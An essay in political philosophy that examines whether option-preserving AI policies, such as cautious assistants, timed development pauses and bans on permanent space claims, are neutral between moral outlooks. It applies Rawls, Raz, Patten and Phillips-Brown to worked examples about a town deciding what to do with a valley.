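# Neutral aims and unequal effects in AI policies that preserve the status quo

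## AI policies that hold the status quo, and the claim that they are neutral

A status-quo policy for artificial intelligence is an interim rule under which an AI system, its developer or a government avoids irreversible changes while some question of value remains undecided. Its aim is option preservation, which means keeping future courses of action available, whichever one people later choose. An AI assistant can serve this aim by refusing to sign a perpetual contract, a laboratory by delaying a release, and governments by agreeing to a treaty that forbids anyone to own an asteroid.

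Supporters often think of these policies as neutral. If a rule only delays a decision, people who want humanity to settle the galaxy and people who want it to stay on Earth both keep their chance to win the argument later, so the rule seems to favor neither group's moral or political outlook. Whether it is actually neutral depends on what "neutral" means and on what would have happened without the rule.

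One reason to leave questions of value to humans is that people disagree about what a good future contains, and an AI built to bring about one group's answer would impose it on everyone else. Even if a whole generation agreed, it could be wrong. Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* reports that the philosopher William MacAskill fears "value lock-in", an event after which one set of values persists for an extremely long time. A dominant AI that carries out fixed rules could cause this, and so could a world government.

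Some people draw the opposite conclusion from the same fear. An essay in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation that also publishes MacAskill's work, makes a case for handing consequential decisions to AIs, arguing that they will decide much better than humans. It argues that an AI that locked in something close to current human values would probably miss almost all possible value, so the AIs in charge should revise their values in response to philosophical argument. Both camps want today's values to stay open to revision, but they disagree about who should revise them.

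### What an AI would do in the meantime

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), has given the most detailed account of an AI that waits for people to make up their minds. His account builds on a modest definition from *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018), which calls an AI aligned with H, the person it works for, when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". On the podcast AXRP (2021), he used the more specific name "intent alignment". The people an AI works for are called its principals.

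The definition concerns motive and leaves out knowledge and skill. Suppose an assistant buys apples for its principal because it believes she likes them, when in fact she prefers oranges. Christiano counts the assistant as aligned, since it was trying to get her what she wanted. An aligned assistant would also consider whether to ask her first, given how much the choice matters to her, how sure it is of her preference, and how annoying the question would be. He concedes that the definition is imprecise, because nobody has said exactly what "trying" means for a machine, and what its principal "wants" is even harder to define.

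The hardest case is when H does not know what they want. For this case, *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) proposes that the AI keep people safe, let them deliberate however they like, maximise option value in the meantime, and then do what they decide. In a later discussion titled *How is ARC planning to use ELK?*, a commenter asked about people whose present wants include things they would rather not want. Christiano replied that he would be happy with AI that gave people the time, space and safety to work out what they want, and that preserved option value through its actions in the world. He wrote that people should decide when and how AI enters their moral deliberation, and that the pressure to deploy before a competitor should not determine this.

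An AI with no settled goal still has to tell good actions from bad ones. An extract in the same discussion, from ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI to report honestly what it knows, outlines a method. A person today judges only what happens to her over the next 24 hours and says whom she would trust to judge after that, by default a slightly later version of herself. That delegate picks another, and so on through many rounds. The later delegates have learned enough to assess the far future, so the person can assign value to things she does not yet understand by deferring to them. The AI needs no theory of the good at the outset, but it does need her judgment about which successors are trustworthy, which is already a judgment about what matters in a person.

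People who postpone their choice of goals still do a lot while they wait. Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that wins a similar amount of "flexible influence". Flexible influence is money, position and knowledge that people can use for whatever purpose they later choose. If the assumption holds, people who wait lose little influence to an AI that already has its goals.

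Wei Dai, commenting on the essay, doubted that such an AI could both defer to its principals and compete. He argued that an AI that respects its principals' mistakes will do much worse than one that understands their goals correctly and plans for them with superhuman skill, especially if unaligned AIs can exploit those mistakes. Christiano answered that he had broad preferences in mind, such as wanting to acquire influence for later use. Dai pointed out that Christiano's earlier essays had described much narrower preferences, such as getting an appointment scheduled for Tuesday, and other readers were unsure which he meant. The difference matters for neutrality because booking appointments changes little, but an AI that accumulates flexible influence for its principals is taking a share of something other people also want.

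### Option value

Option value is what a decision-maker gains by being able to choose later, with better information, instead of now. Take a town that owns an empty valley and can either flood it for a reservoir or build houses on it. Neither can be undone. The use that the townspeople would endorse after full reflection is worth 100 to them and the other use is worth 20, and at present each is equally likely to be the right one. If the town chooses today it can expect

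0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60.

If a year of study would reveal the right use for certain, the town gets 100 by waiting. The option to choose later is therefore worth 40. If the year's delay costs 10, the town comes out 30 ahead.

Whether waiting is better depends on how accurate the study is. If it identifies the right use with probability *p*, waiting yields an expected 20 + 80*p* − 10, which exceeds 60 only when *p* is above 0.625. If the study is right 60 per cent of the time, waiting yields an expected 58, so the town does better to choose at once. The case for deferring therefore depends on an estimate that the gain from deliberation will exceed the loss from delay, and on both options still being available at the end of the year.

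### Three cases

The cautious assistant is an AI that carries out ordinary requests but declines irreversible steps while its principals are still deliberating. It will draft the town's contracts, commission surveys and manage its money, but it will not open the sluices. This is a small-scale version of Christiano's proposal with caution added. Intent alignment by itself does not make an AI cautious, because an intent-aligned AI will help flood the valley if the council has decided to flood it. The caution comes from the principals' indecision or from a separate rule that the developer imposes.

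In a timed pause, a developer or government halts the training or deployment of the most capable AI systems for a stated term, and the halt lapses unless someone renews it. MacAskill, in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, lists a general effort to slow the intelligence explosion (rapid progress in which AI speeds up the making of better AI) among the ways to keep options open. Slowing is a looser idea than a halt with an end date, and MacAskill describes the essay's ideas as "more like proof of concept" than finished proposals. People also want pauses to give engineers time to make a system safe. Such a pause can have the same terms and length as one meant for moral deliberation, so readers can't tell its aim from the text alone.

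Arel (2025), in *Is Optimal Reflection Competitive with Extinction Risk Reduction?*, sketches a selective policy that would slow unpredictable, harmful and dangerous uses of AI and speed up uses in health, education and governance. Somebody would have to sort the uses into those groups. A uniform halt avoids that task, but it would also stop AI medical research.

The third case is a ban on permanent claims, such as ownership of resources in space. Expeditions and temporary use may continue, but no state, company or AI acting for them may acquire lasting title until people have agreed on how to divide the resources. MacAskill gives two reasons for delay in *How to make the future better*. First, a country or company could turn a temporary technological lead into permanent superiority by seizing unowned resources within the solar system, where the energy available is perhaps a billion times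 what sunlight brings to Earth. Second, almost all the resources that anyone will ever use lie beyond the solar system, so their first allocation could shape the future for a very long time. He suggests that we might want to put off widespread extraction and settlement. Arel raises the stricter option of prohibiting anyone from leaving the solar system, or perhaps the galaxy, until humanity has finished reflecting.

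That condition comes from the long reflection, an idea that MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord popularised. Arel describes it as a period of anywhere from centuries to millions of years, which humanity would enter once it had made itself safe from extinction and similar catastrophes. Humanity would use the time to study moral philosophy and its own long-term aims before making any irrevocable decision about its civilisation. MacAskill discussed the idea with Robert Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast, in an interview that the reading list for *Long reflection* dates to January 2018. In an extract in *Quotes about the long reflection*, he recommends further work in moral philosophy and, for the future, "ensuring that we keep our options open". His more recent term is "viatopia", which *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* explains as a temporary state of society from which people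 can steer towards a near-best future.

Critics doubt that humanity could reach such a period with its options intact. Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, asks whether there is any way to reach it. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long reflection* records a sharper objection, that removing nearly all existential risk would almost certainly require the large, irreversible decisions people were supposed to save for the reflection, such as those about global governance, space settlement and the enhancement of human minds. The same difficulty can arise in the smaller cases. A pause may need a powerful inspectorate to enforce it, which may be hard to dismantle afterwards.

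### Taking no side

Arel states the claim of neutrality most directly. He says that optimal reflection, his name for the best feasible process of this kind, differs from other forms of lock-in because it "doesn't commit to specific values" and instead sets up a process for humanity to find out which values it wants to enact. He posted the text as a draft for reviewers and said he did not yet endorse its conclusions, so it is better evidence of how people in this debate think than of a settled position. Arel also holds that humanity may have only a short time to lock in the reflective process, and that doing so is essential. This is awkward for the claim of neutrality because people who reject the process, perhaps because they think scripture has already answered the question, would be bound by it.

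Christiano makes a more limited claim, writing that intent alignment is "not the problem of figuring out which thing is right". He leaves moral questions for others to work on, and does not promise that an AI built this way will treat every moral view equally well.

### From states to developers

Philosophers developed the ideal of neutrality with states in mind. A government can tax and imprison its citizens, and most of them cannot easily leave. John Rawls and other liberals asked how a government may use this power when citizens disagree about the good, meaning what makes a life, a society or a future worth having. They answered, roughly, that it should not use this power to promote one conception of the good over the others that reasonable citizens hold.

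A large AI developer resembles a state in some of the ways that made neutrality seem important for states. A single decision about what its assistant will refuse applies to users in many countries, who hold opposing moral views. Releasing the product also affects people who have never used it. If competition pushes every firm to deploy, a society's values may shift without anyone having chosen the change, which was Christiano's complaint. MacAskill's argument about space covers the extreme case, in which a company outgrows whole countries without needing military action.

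In other respects, an AI developer is not much like a state. It cannot jail anyone, and customers who dislike its assistant can often switch to another. Liberals defend the freedom of newspapers, churches and charities to take sides, and a small AI firm with a declared moral outlook could ask for the same freedom. A duty of neutrality looks plausible for a developer mainly where users cannot easily switch or where its choices bind people who never agreed to them.

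The analogy is therefore weakest for the cautious assistant, unless a handful of assistants come to handle most of what people do. A pause ordered by a government is an act of state, so the theory applies to it directly. A company that pauses alone restrains only itself and may let a rival take the lead. States would have to enforce a ban on permanent claims in space, and the ban would bind everyone, including people not yet born.

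In the valley example, a resident who is certain that the reservoir is right values building it today at 100. She values waiting at 90 if the study supports the reservoir and 10 if it does not, so the delay can only leave her worse off. Her neighbour, who has no settled view, gains from it. The council may not have meant to help either of them, and it could have given both the same reason for the delay. Timing can matter in bargaining too. Forethought's *Better Futures* points out that people who would be content today with a modest amount of most goods may want more without limit once they are very rich, so the same procedure for dividing resources could give very different results at different dates.

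Political philosophers distinguish neutrality of aim, of justification, of effect and of treatment. A delay like the council's may meet one of these standards and fail another, for example if the reasons for it are neutral but its effects are not. Whether it is neutral also depends on what it is compared with. The resident who wants her reservoir does worse under the delay than if the council built it today, but far better than if the council had sold the valley for houses.

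## Neutral aims, neutral reasons, neutral effects and neutral treatment

Philosophers disagree about whether a policy's neutrality should be judged by the reasons for it or by its effects. Waldron (1998) points out in *Neutrality, Political* that a principle of neutrality is indeterminate until someone specifies whether it requires neutral reasons for legislation or, more demandingly, equal impact. He thinks the choice should reflect the deeper values people appeal to when they defend neutrality.

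### Rawls on neutral aims

Rawls (1988), in *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good*, set out to correct several misunderstandings of his theory, including the idea that it is arbitrarily biased in favour of individualism. He later reworked the article as Lecture V of *Political Liberalism*. By the priority of right he meant that principles of justice come first and limit which conceptions of the good people may pursue. He did not like the word "neutrality", because some of its connotations are misleading and others suggest principles that no state could follow, but he used it after distinguishing three possible meanings.

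A procedure for settling disputes is procedurally neutral if its defenders can justify it without appealing to any moral values or, since that looks impossible, by appealing only to values such as impartiality, consistency and an equal chance for each party to state its case. Rawls did not claim this kind of neutrality for his own theory, because its principles of justice and the ideas of the person and of society behind them are substantive.

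Neutrality of aim means that the state does not design its institutions and policies to favour any comprehensive doctrine, which is a religious, moral or philosophical view covering most of life. Rawls considered a strong version, in which the state would give everyone an equal opportunity to advance any conception of the good. He rejected it because some conceptions, such as a slaveholder's, require violating other people's rights. He accepted a version limited to permissible conceptions, and also accepted that the state must not do anything intended to favour one doctrine over another or to give its followers more assistance.

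Neutrality of effect or influence would forbid the state from doing anything that makes people more likely to accept one conception of the good than another, unless it also cancels or compensates for the difference. Rawls gave this up as impracticable.

People who call Rawls's theory neutral often mean that the argument for it is neutral. *Neutrality* (2014), an entry in the *Cambridge Rawls Lexicon* edited by Mandle and Reidy, explains this sense of the word. Rawls asks readers to imagine people choosing principles of justice from behind a veil of ignorance, where they do not know their own conceptions of a good life, so the argument for the principles cannot presuppose that any one conception is true. A government planning a timed pause could apply the same test by asking whether its reasons would persuade someone who did not know whether she wanted machines to transform human life. If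 they would, the pause has a neutral justification, though its effects on people who do have a view might still be very unequal.

### Raz on equal help and hindrance

Joseph Raz, who opposed neutrality as a political ideal, defined it more strictly in chapter 5 of *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). In what he calls the primary sense, someone is neutral between two parties only if she can affect their fortunes, helps or hinders them equally, and does so for reasons that essentially depend on the equal effect. He calls this principled neutrality. By-product neutrality drops the condition about reasons, so a person can be neutral by accident. Iwasa (2010), in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*, sets out these definitions and defends Raz against a critic.

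Rawls therefore requires only that the state does not intend to favour anyone, whereas Raz requires a principled neutral to act because the effect is equal, and the effect must in fact be equal. Suppose a laboratory halts training for six months to repair a security fault. It is not trying to help people who welcome advanced AI or people who fear it, so the halt has a neutral aim. It is not an instance of principled neutrality, because the laboratory would have halted training whatever the effect on either group. If the halt happens to benefit or harm both groups equally, it is neutral as a by-product, but otherwise Raz would not call it neutral.

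Conduct can be neutral by Raz's definition and still be unfair. Raz takes an example from the philosopher Alan Montefiore, in which two children each ask their father for support in a quarrel. If the father stays out of it, or helps both equally, the older and stronger child will win. Raz concludes that neutrality and fairness are different ideas, and that in some circumstances there is no reason to be neutral. An AI assistant could be in the father's position if it gave equal help to a mining company and a village negotiating over the same valley, when the company already had a team of lawyers.

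Equal help also needs a measure, and Raz distinguishes two. The first is each person's chance of living by the conception of the good he already holds. The second adds his likelihood of adopting one conception rather than another. Raz assumes that defenders of neutrality want both to be equal. Wojciech Sadurski, a legal philosopher, replied in 1990 that liberals could realistically equalise people's chances of living by the views they already hold, but could not equalise the chances of adoption and did not need to.

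A ban on permanent claims in space might affect these two chances differently. People who already want to found a permanent colony on Mars could not do so while the ban lasted, though they might keep all their supporters. After a century of the ban, perhaps few young people would ever meet anyone who takes the idea seriously.

Neutrality can be comprehensive or narrow, depending on which resources count. Comprehensive neutrality means helping or hindering the parties equally in everything relevant to their conflict. Narrow neutrality covers only the activities and resources that the parties would not want if they were not in conflict. A country that supplies weapons to one side in a war breaches narrow neutrality, while a country that just continues to supply food to one side breaches only comprehensive neutrality. Similarly, an AI assistant might be narrowly neutral because it refuses to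 write campaign leaflets for either the reservoir party or the housing party, but still manage both parties' investments. If one party has ten times the capital, the same rate of return gives it ten times as much new money for later campaigns.

Raz argued that conflicts over the good are comprehensive, because people use all their resources to pursue a good life. Sadurski replied that each conception of the good usually depends on some specific resources and protections. A man whom an atheist state bars from the priesthood will not be satisfied with more sport or foreign travel, so the state can consider only what becoming a priest requires. Iwasa objected that a state that lets this man become a priest is siding against people who want a communal atheist life.

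Sadurski is surely right that some resources matter much more to an outlook than others. But his approach is harder to apply to AI, because the same general-purpose system gives legal advice, manages money and writes persuasive prose. A developer cannot easily supply the equivalent of food while withholding the equivalent of weapons.

Iwasa gives his own argument that equal effects are almost never available. If two people want some good in the amounts −4 and 6, the state can supply 1, which is 5 away from what each of them wants. But if a third person wants 1, no amount is equally far from all three. Iwasa adds that the state could come closer to neutrality by supplying an amount that nobody wants, such as 1,000. This is true only if neutrality is measured by the ratios between the distances. When the state supplies 1,000, the distances are 1,004, 994 and 999, so the worst-served person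 is 10 units further from his wish than the best-served, compared with 5 units when the state supplies 1. The example shows how rare exact equality is. It also shows that anyone who compares effects has to say whether differences or ratios matter, since a policy that is terrible for everybody can count as nearly neutral when measured by ratios.

### Where aims and reasons come apart

Other writers classify neutrality differently. In a 1989 article, Will Kymlicka distinguishes justificatory neutrality, which concerns the reasons for a policy, from consequential neutrality, which concerns its results. In 1990, Richard Arneson separated "procedure" from "aim" within the category of intentions. His "procedure" concerns the reasons for a policy and is easily confused with Rawls's procedural neutrality, which concerns the values behind a procedure for settling disputes.

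Patten's *Liberal Neutrality* (2012) keeps Arneson's division but uses "justification" for what Arneson calls "procedure". A state violates neutrality of aim when it adopts a policy to make some conception of the good more or less successful. It violates neutrality of justification when its fundamental reason for the policy involves a judgment about the value of some conception of the good.

Neutral aims and neutral reasons usually go together, since people tend to promote what they think valuable, but a policy can have one without the other. A government might fear riots between enthusiasts for human enhancement and their opponents, and order a pause in AI development so that the enthusiasts' movement loses momentum, without having any opinion on whether enhancement is good. Its aim is not neutral, because it wants one outlook to do worse, but its reason is neutral, because a concern for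 public order does not rank the outlooks.

Suppose a founder thinks a contemplative religious order's way of life is superior to all others. As a tribute to the order, she has her company's assistant wait a day before taking any major step. She neither expects nor intends this to win the order recruits. Her aim is therefore neutral, but her justification violates neutrality because it relies on ranking one way of life above the rest.

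### Patten's dilemma

Patten sorts the definitions using a scheme in which a state with intentions I adopts a policy P with expected effects E. Neutrality of aim and neutrality of justification both concern I, while neutrality of effect concerns E. Patten argues that we can't identify the policies people ordinarily regard as neutral by looking at either I or E.

Tests of intention count too many policies as neutral. An established church seems a clear breach of neutrality, because the state gives it an official privilege that no other religion receives. If legislators establish the church because they believe its doctrines, the policy fails a test of intention. But suppose they have no idea whether the doctrines are true. They establish the majority's church because many citizens will then see the state as more legitimate, and the state's other objectives will be easier to pursue. They aim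 at these social consequences and justify the policy by saying that the consequences are desirable. The policy is then neutral by both tests of intention, even though the state still officially prefers one religion.

The same thing could happen with a ban on permanent claims in space. Suppose the governments drafting the treaty exempt every claim that companies registered before a certain date, because reopening old registrations would take years of paperwork. Nobody intends to favour the early companies or thinks their plans for space are better. The treaty still lets them keep permanent claims, which it denies to everyone else.

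A test of effects has the opposite fault. Patten's version forbids a policy that makes some conception of the good more or less successful, relative to an appropriate baseline, unless other policies offset the difference by changing its rivals' success to the same degree. Raz thought there were no rational grounds for preferring one baseline to another. Patten adapts his account of success from Raz: a conception is more successful when it has more adherents or when they find it easier to pursue.

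By this standard, almost nothing a state does is neutral. Boring and unpopular ways of life are harder to sustain when the law protects basic liberties than when it locks people into them. A fair distribution of income makes life harder for people with expensive tastes. Liberals do not think they owe compensation for these results, so Patten infers that they recognise no general duty to keep effects neutral.

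One could dispute either half of the dilemma. Someone who thinks neutrality is a rule about which reasons officials may act on can accept that the established church is neutral and still object to it on other grounds, such as the insult to people of other faiths. The half about effects depends on treating neutrality as all or nothing. If neutrality comes in degrees, some policies can be more neutral than others even though every policy has some unequal effects.

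### Neutral treatment

Patten's own proposal is neutrality of treatment, which a state violates when its policies accommodate some conceptions of the good more than others. A policy accommodates a conception if people can expect the policy, together with whatever else the conception needs, to make that conception more successful.

Although this definition mentions success, Patten distinguishes it from neutrality of effect with the case of a philanthropist who has money for two worthy projects. She could divide the money to make their success as equal as possible, or she could give them equal amounts. If one project is twice as expensive to run, the two rules lead to different gifts. Money counts as an input because of what it tends to produce, but she can measure it before seeing any results.

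He then gives an example in which the state taxes the goods used in one way of life at 15 per cent and those used in a rival way of life at 25 per cent. This is unequal treatment even if the state does not want to promote the first way of life and does not think it better. It is still unequal treatment if the difference in tax has no effect on how many people follow each.

In another example, equal treatment produces unequal results. A local authority that used to ban team sports on a field now lets any group sign up to play the sport of its choice. Many residents want to play softball, but only a handful want to play cricket. The softball players now have somewhere to play. The cricketers have the same right to the field, but there are too few of them for a proper game.

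Patten describes three strategies for a state that wants to treat conceptions of the good equally.

- *Privatization.* The state withdraws from the goods and activities that people use in pursuing their conceptions and applies one set of general rules to everybody, as it does when it protects basic liberties or leaves the allocation of goods to a market.
- *Generic entanglement.* The state provides services that are useful in nearly every way of life. A fire brigade that protects a synagogue helps the congregation, but it would do the same for any other building.
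- *Evenhandedness.* The state supports particular activities but does roughly the same for their rivals, for instance by building a skateboard park and then skating rinks, swimming pools and squash courts.

Supporters of status-quo policies usually compare them to a fire brigade, because people of any outlook can use time to think. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because nearly everyone wants a fire put out, but a resident who is already certain that their valley should be a reservoir has no use for another year of study.

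People can clearly judge whether treatment is neutral only when they agree on the unit of assistance and on who belongs in the comparison. The sports field is equally open to softball and cricket, but it is less suitable for someone who wants to fly kites there or someone who wants it left as a meadow. Patten could reply that, under his evenhandedness strategy, the authority should do something comparable for them elsewhere. But the authority must then decide what is comparable to a sports field, and it has no measure for this as simple as a sum of money.

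### When neutral reasons are not enough

A dispute in Germany shows that testing whether a policy's reasons are neutral can settle little. School authorities in Baden-Württemberg refused to appoint a Muslim woman who had completed her teacher training, because she insisted on wearing a headscarf in class. The Federal Constitutional Court held that existing legislation did not permit the refusal and called for clearer law on religious symbols. German states have since tried banning all religious symbols for teachers, allowing all of them, and banning only those considered political, sexist or fundamentalist. Critics have attacked each approach as not neutral.

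A state can defend a general ban by arguing that teachers represent a secular state, or defend permission by appealing to freedom of religion. Neither reason depends on judging one religion truer or better than another, so neutrality of justification allows both laws.

Some philosophers conclude that a neutral justification is necessary for a neutral state but not sufficient. On their view, neutrality has a hands-off element and an equality element. The hands-off element requires the state to stay out of certain matters and to keep conceptions of the good out of its reasons for having a rule. The equality element requires the state to show equal concern for people with different conceptions of the good when it puts the rule into practice. Officials may, and sometimes must, consider those conceptions then, because otherwise they will not notice whom the rule burdens.

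Suppose an AI developer has to take its assistant offline for maintenance one day a week. The reason for the maintenance is neutral, and any day would do. The developer picks Friday because that suits its engineers, and Muslim charities lose the assistant on the day they need it most. On the twofold view, the inconvenience matters morally if the developer could easily have avoided it, the same group keeps bearing such inconveniences, and the group had no fair chance to argue for another day. A developer that never asked its users cannot defend its choice by saying that the reason for maintenance was technical.

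The requirement to consult is useful partly because rules that apply to everyone can still strongly favor some groups over others. Governments have persecuted religious minorities by forbidding everyone to do something that only those minorities did. Legislators sometimes intended this, but in other cases they did not know the practice existed.

Even with consultation, the two elements still conflict. In the German schools, keeping the state out of religion suggests that teachers should not display religious symbols at all, while equal concern suggests that a devout candidate should be able to become a teacher without giving up her religious dress. How much weight each element deserves depends on the situation, so officials can use the twofold view to identify the competing concerns but not to decide between them.

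### Neutrality in algorithms

In *Algorithmic neutrality*, Phillips-Brown (2023) counts an algorithmic system as neutral only if no value outside the system's aim affects its results. By "aim" he means roughly what the system is for. He lets readers substitute another word, and "function" avoids confusion with neutrality of aim, which concerns whether a policymaker is trying to help or hinder an outlook.

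A photocopier's function is to copy. Many modern photocopiers will not copy banknotes because their makers gave some weight to protecting the currency, so these machines do not copy neutrally. A search engine's function is to return relevant results. An operator who ranks its own products above more relevant pages gives weight to its financial interests, so the engine is not neutral. The company's purpose of earning money does not change this, since Phillips-Brown is concerned with what makes something a search engine.

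He argues that search engines cannot be neutral even in principle. A child who types "hurricane" out of curiosity might find one page with a detailed account of how hurricanes form and another, shorter page on Hurricane Katrina. The first page is more informative, and the second is about a famous storm. Relevance includes both qualities but doesn't determine how much each should count, so the operator must bring in some other value to weigh them.

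Phillips-Brown says that an outside value *supplements* the system's function when it fills a gap like this, and *overrides* the function when it pushes a less relevant page above a more relevant one. Operators can avoid overriding the function but not supplementing it. He does not think this makes every search engine objectionable, because he considers neutrality neither good nor bad in itself. For example, a search engine that refuses to return images of child abuse is better for not being neutral.

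The distinction between overriding and supplementing fits the cautious assistant well. If its function is to do what its principals want, and they have plainly decided to flood the valley, a developer's rule against irreversible steps overrides that function, as the photocopier's refusal does. If they are still undecided, their wishes do not settle what the assistant should do, and caution supplements them. A developer could also define the assistant's function as keeping its principals' options open, so that the caution is no longer external, but the assistant would then pass the test only because of how the developer chose to describe it. Phillips-Brown notes that his account takes a system's function as given, and that building systems with certain functions may advantage some ways of life over others.

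A developer could make the more modest claim that its assistant is *locally* neutral, meaning that values of a certain kind, such as political ones, play no role in what it does. An assistant can be neutral in this sense and still give some people grounds for complaint. Phillips-Brown imagines a small party that struggles for public attention. A search engine gives heavy weight to salience, for non-political reasons, and therefore ranks pages about the party low. The party has some standing to complain, because the operator could just as well have given salience less weight. It would have no such complaint if its pages were less relevant under every weighting.

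He finds the same kind of gap wherever a system has to apply an arbitrary threshold, for instance when a foster-care algorithm labels children as being at "high risk" of abuse. A cautious assistant needs a threshold for how long a step would have to take to undo before it counts as "irreversible". If a felled forest takes 150 years to grow back, an assistant with a threshold of 100 years will refuse to arrange the felling, and one with a threshold of 200 years will go ahead. Neither number follows from the meaning of "irreversible". Foresters who lose out under the 100-year threshold could say, like the small party, that the developer might just as well have chosen 200.

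Choosing at random would not make a choice neutral in every respect. Phillips-Brown describes a newspaper that can interview only one of six presidential candidates, two of them Democrats and four Republicans. If it draws lots among the candidates, the interview goes to a Republican two times in three. If it draws lots between the parties, each Democrat has a one-in-four chance and each Republican one in eight. The newspaper can be neutral between candidates or between parties, but not both. Anyone who applies Patten's idea of equal treatment faces the same choice, because equal assistance for each outlook means unequal assistance per person when some outlooks have many more adherents than others.

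### The cautious assistant under the four tests

Suppose the developer of the town's assistant has given it a standing rule against taking irreversible steps while a question of value is unresolved. Some residents want to flood the valley, some want to build houses there, and others want to leave it empty. During the debate, an official tells the assistant to open the sluices, and it declines.

| Test | What to ask | Result |
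|---|---|---|
| Neutrality of aim | Did the developer adopt the rule in order to make any of the three outlooks more or less successful? | Passes if the developer only wanted to leave the choice to the town. |
| Neutrality of justification | Does the basic reason for the rule depend on ranking one outlook above another? | Passes if the reason is only that the town has not decided. Fails if the developer believes that untouched land, or a cautious way of life, is better. |
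| Neutrality of effect | Compared with an assistant that has no such rule, do all three groups gain or lose equally? | Fails. The reservoir's supporters lose time, and the valley stays empty for now, as the third group wants. |
| Neutrality of treatment | Does the rule give each group the same assistance or hindrance? | Depends on whether the rule covers every kind of permanent step, including legal ones. |

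Of these results, a developer can do most about the one for treatment. A rule against irreversible steps applies the same terms to everyone, like the sports field, but it also puts a heavier burden on a kind of act that only some groups need, like the tax of 15 and 25 per cent. If the assistant refuses to flood the valley or let builders pour foundations, but will register a perpetual conservation covenant, a legal promise never to build there, it gives the third group a permanent victory and denies one to the other two. If it also declines the covenant, it treats all three alike in the sense that no group can use the assistant to make its choice permanent. The valley will still be empty while the town deliberates, so the third group will have what it wants during that time.

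## Whether keeping options open can be justified without taking sides

A developer who forbids the town's assistant to open the sluices may say that her only reason is the town's indecision. But people often act before everyone agrees, and indecision is a reason to wait only if several other things are true as well. Written out in full, the argument for waiting looks like this:

1. Nobody yet knows which outlook is right, or which one people will endorse after reflection.
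2. Whichever outlook that turns out to be, its followers may need time and resources later to act on it.
3. Irreversible steps taken now may destroy those resources or use up that time.
4. So the followers of every outlook have a reason to accept a period of waiting.
5. This reason does not rank any outlook above another.

The fourth claim is meant to follow from the first three, but people can accept those three and still deny it. For each of the five claims, some people would reject it because of their values. If the argument persuades only people with certain values, it may not be neutral.

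### Certainty

A resident who is sure that the valley should become a reservoir does not accept that nobody knows what should be done with it. She might say that the council's ignorance is no reason for her to wait.

People who disagree about values can still treat each other's judgments as legitimate. Rudisill's *The Neutrality of the State and Its Justification In Rawls and Mill* gives three possible grounds for this: more than one judgment may be right, there may be no right answer, or the matter may be too uncertain for anyone to rule a judgment out. Only uncertainty is a clear reason to wait. If the reservoir and the houses are equally right, the town could toss a coin today and save the cost of the study. If there is no right answer, a study can't find one, although the residents' wishes may still change.

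A supporter of waiting could instead tell the resident that, although she may know what is right, she doesn't know who will win. Suppose the council would otherwise choose today by an even chance, and keep the town's earlier figures of 100 for the right use, 20 for the other and a loss of 10 for the delay. If *r* is the probability that the study leads to a reservoir, waiting is better by her standards only when *r* is above 0.625. A neighbour who is just as certain about the houses will prefer to wait only when *r* is below 0.375. No single estimate of *r* gives both of them a reason to wait, so a council that gave them the same honest forecast would lose the support of at least one. They might both agree to the study if each expected it to favour their side, but then at least one of them would be wrong about the odds.

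They could still agree for another reason. Suppose an immediate choice would start a feud that takes 15 from the value each of them gets, and a year of study would prevent it. Choosing today is then worth 45 to each instead of 60, while waiting, with *r* at one half, is worth 50. Both can prefer to wait without doubting their own views. Religious toleration began in a similar way. Liberal Currents' *Defending Neutrality* recounts that it grew out of political necessity before most nations came to regard it as a human right.

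The council can want to avoid a feud without ranking reservoirs above houses, but acting on that aim gives more weight to people who can cause trouble. If only the builders were likely to riot, the council would have a reason to delay the reservoir but no similar reason to delay the houses.

### Wrongs happening now

Suppose that every spring the river floods a village below the valley, and people drown. Some residents want the reservoir because it would stop the floods, and they believe the town has no right to leave the villagers in danger. The promise that they will still have time and resources later means little to them, because nothing the town does after the spring will help the people who drown this year.

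They can also use the third premise to argue against the policy, because a death is as irreversible as a dam. If the council forbids the dam because it is permanent but accepts the drownings because nobody acted to cause them, it relies on a moral distinction between doing harm and allowing it. Many people accept that distinction, but strict consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, do not.

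A timed pause in AI development raises the same problem. If advanced AI would produce cures, as some people expect, a pause would delay them and some patients would die waiting. A person who thinks AI will probably kill everyone has a selfish reason to accept the pause as well as an altruistic one. Someone who thinks the danger is remote might reasonably prefer the chance of a cure. Their disagreement may be entirely about facts, and if so, a government that acts on the more pessimistic forecast hasn't ranked their values. But if two people agree on the forecast and only one thinks future generations matter far more than today's patients, the government cannot satisfy both.

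The council can weaken the complaint by paying for pumps and flood warnings while the study continues, and by setting a short time limit. Neither measure helps if people still drown. The council would then have to argue that a better decision about the valley is worth those deaths, which is itself a judgment about what matters.

### Option disvalue

Keeping options open also keeps bad options open. Critics of the long reflection use the term "option disvalue" for the expected loss from leaving later people able to choose something terrible. Their examples include losing control of the future altogether, and a deliberation that ends in bad values because people ran it poorly or malevolent people captured it.

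The town's sums show how much this can matter. Suppose the study would identify the right use for certain, so that waiting is worth 90 after the cost of the delay. Now add a probability *q* that whoever controls the council next year will ignore the study and turn the valley into a toxic waste dump, at a value of −200. Choosing today would prevent this. Waiting is then worth

100(1 − *q*) − 200*q* − 10 = 90 − 300*q*,

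and it beats an immediate choice, worth 60, only if *q* is below 0.1. A one-in-ten risk of a very bad successor cancels the entire benefit of a perfect study.

People with this worry may accept that they are uncertain about values, and they need not be in a hurry. But they reject the assumption that irreversible steps mainly threaten what later people will need, because some irreversible steps protect it. Someone whose priority is to prevent extreme suffering might want a permanent ban on settling space, because a larger civilisation could contain far more suffering. She would think it dangerous for a ban on permanent claims to lapse when humanity has finished reflecting.

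Supporters of waiting could respond by closing off the worst options at once and keeping the others. This seems sensible when nearly everyone agrees on what is worst, as with a waste dump that nobody in the town wants. It is harder to do neutrally when people disagree. The reservoir's supporter fears houses and the builder fears a reservoir, so each would close off the other's favourite option. Keeping all but the worst options requires a judgment about which are worst, and the policy will be neutral only among people who share that judgment.

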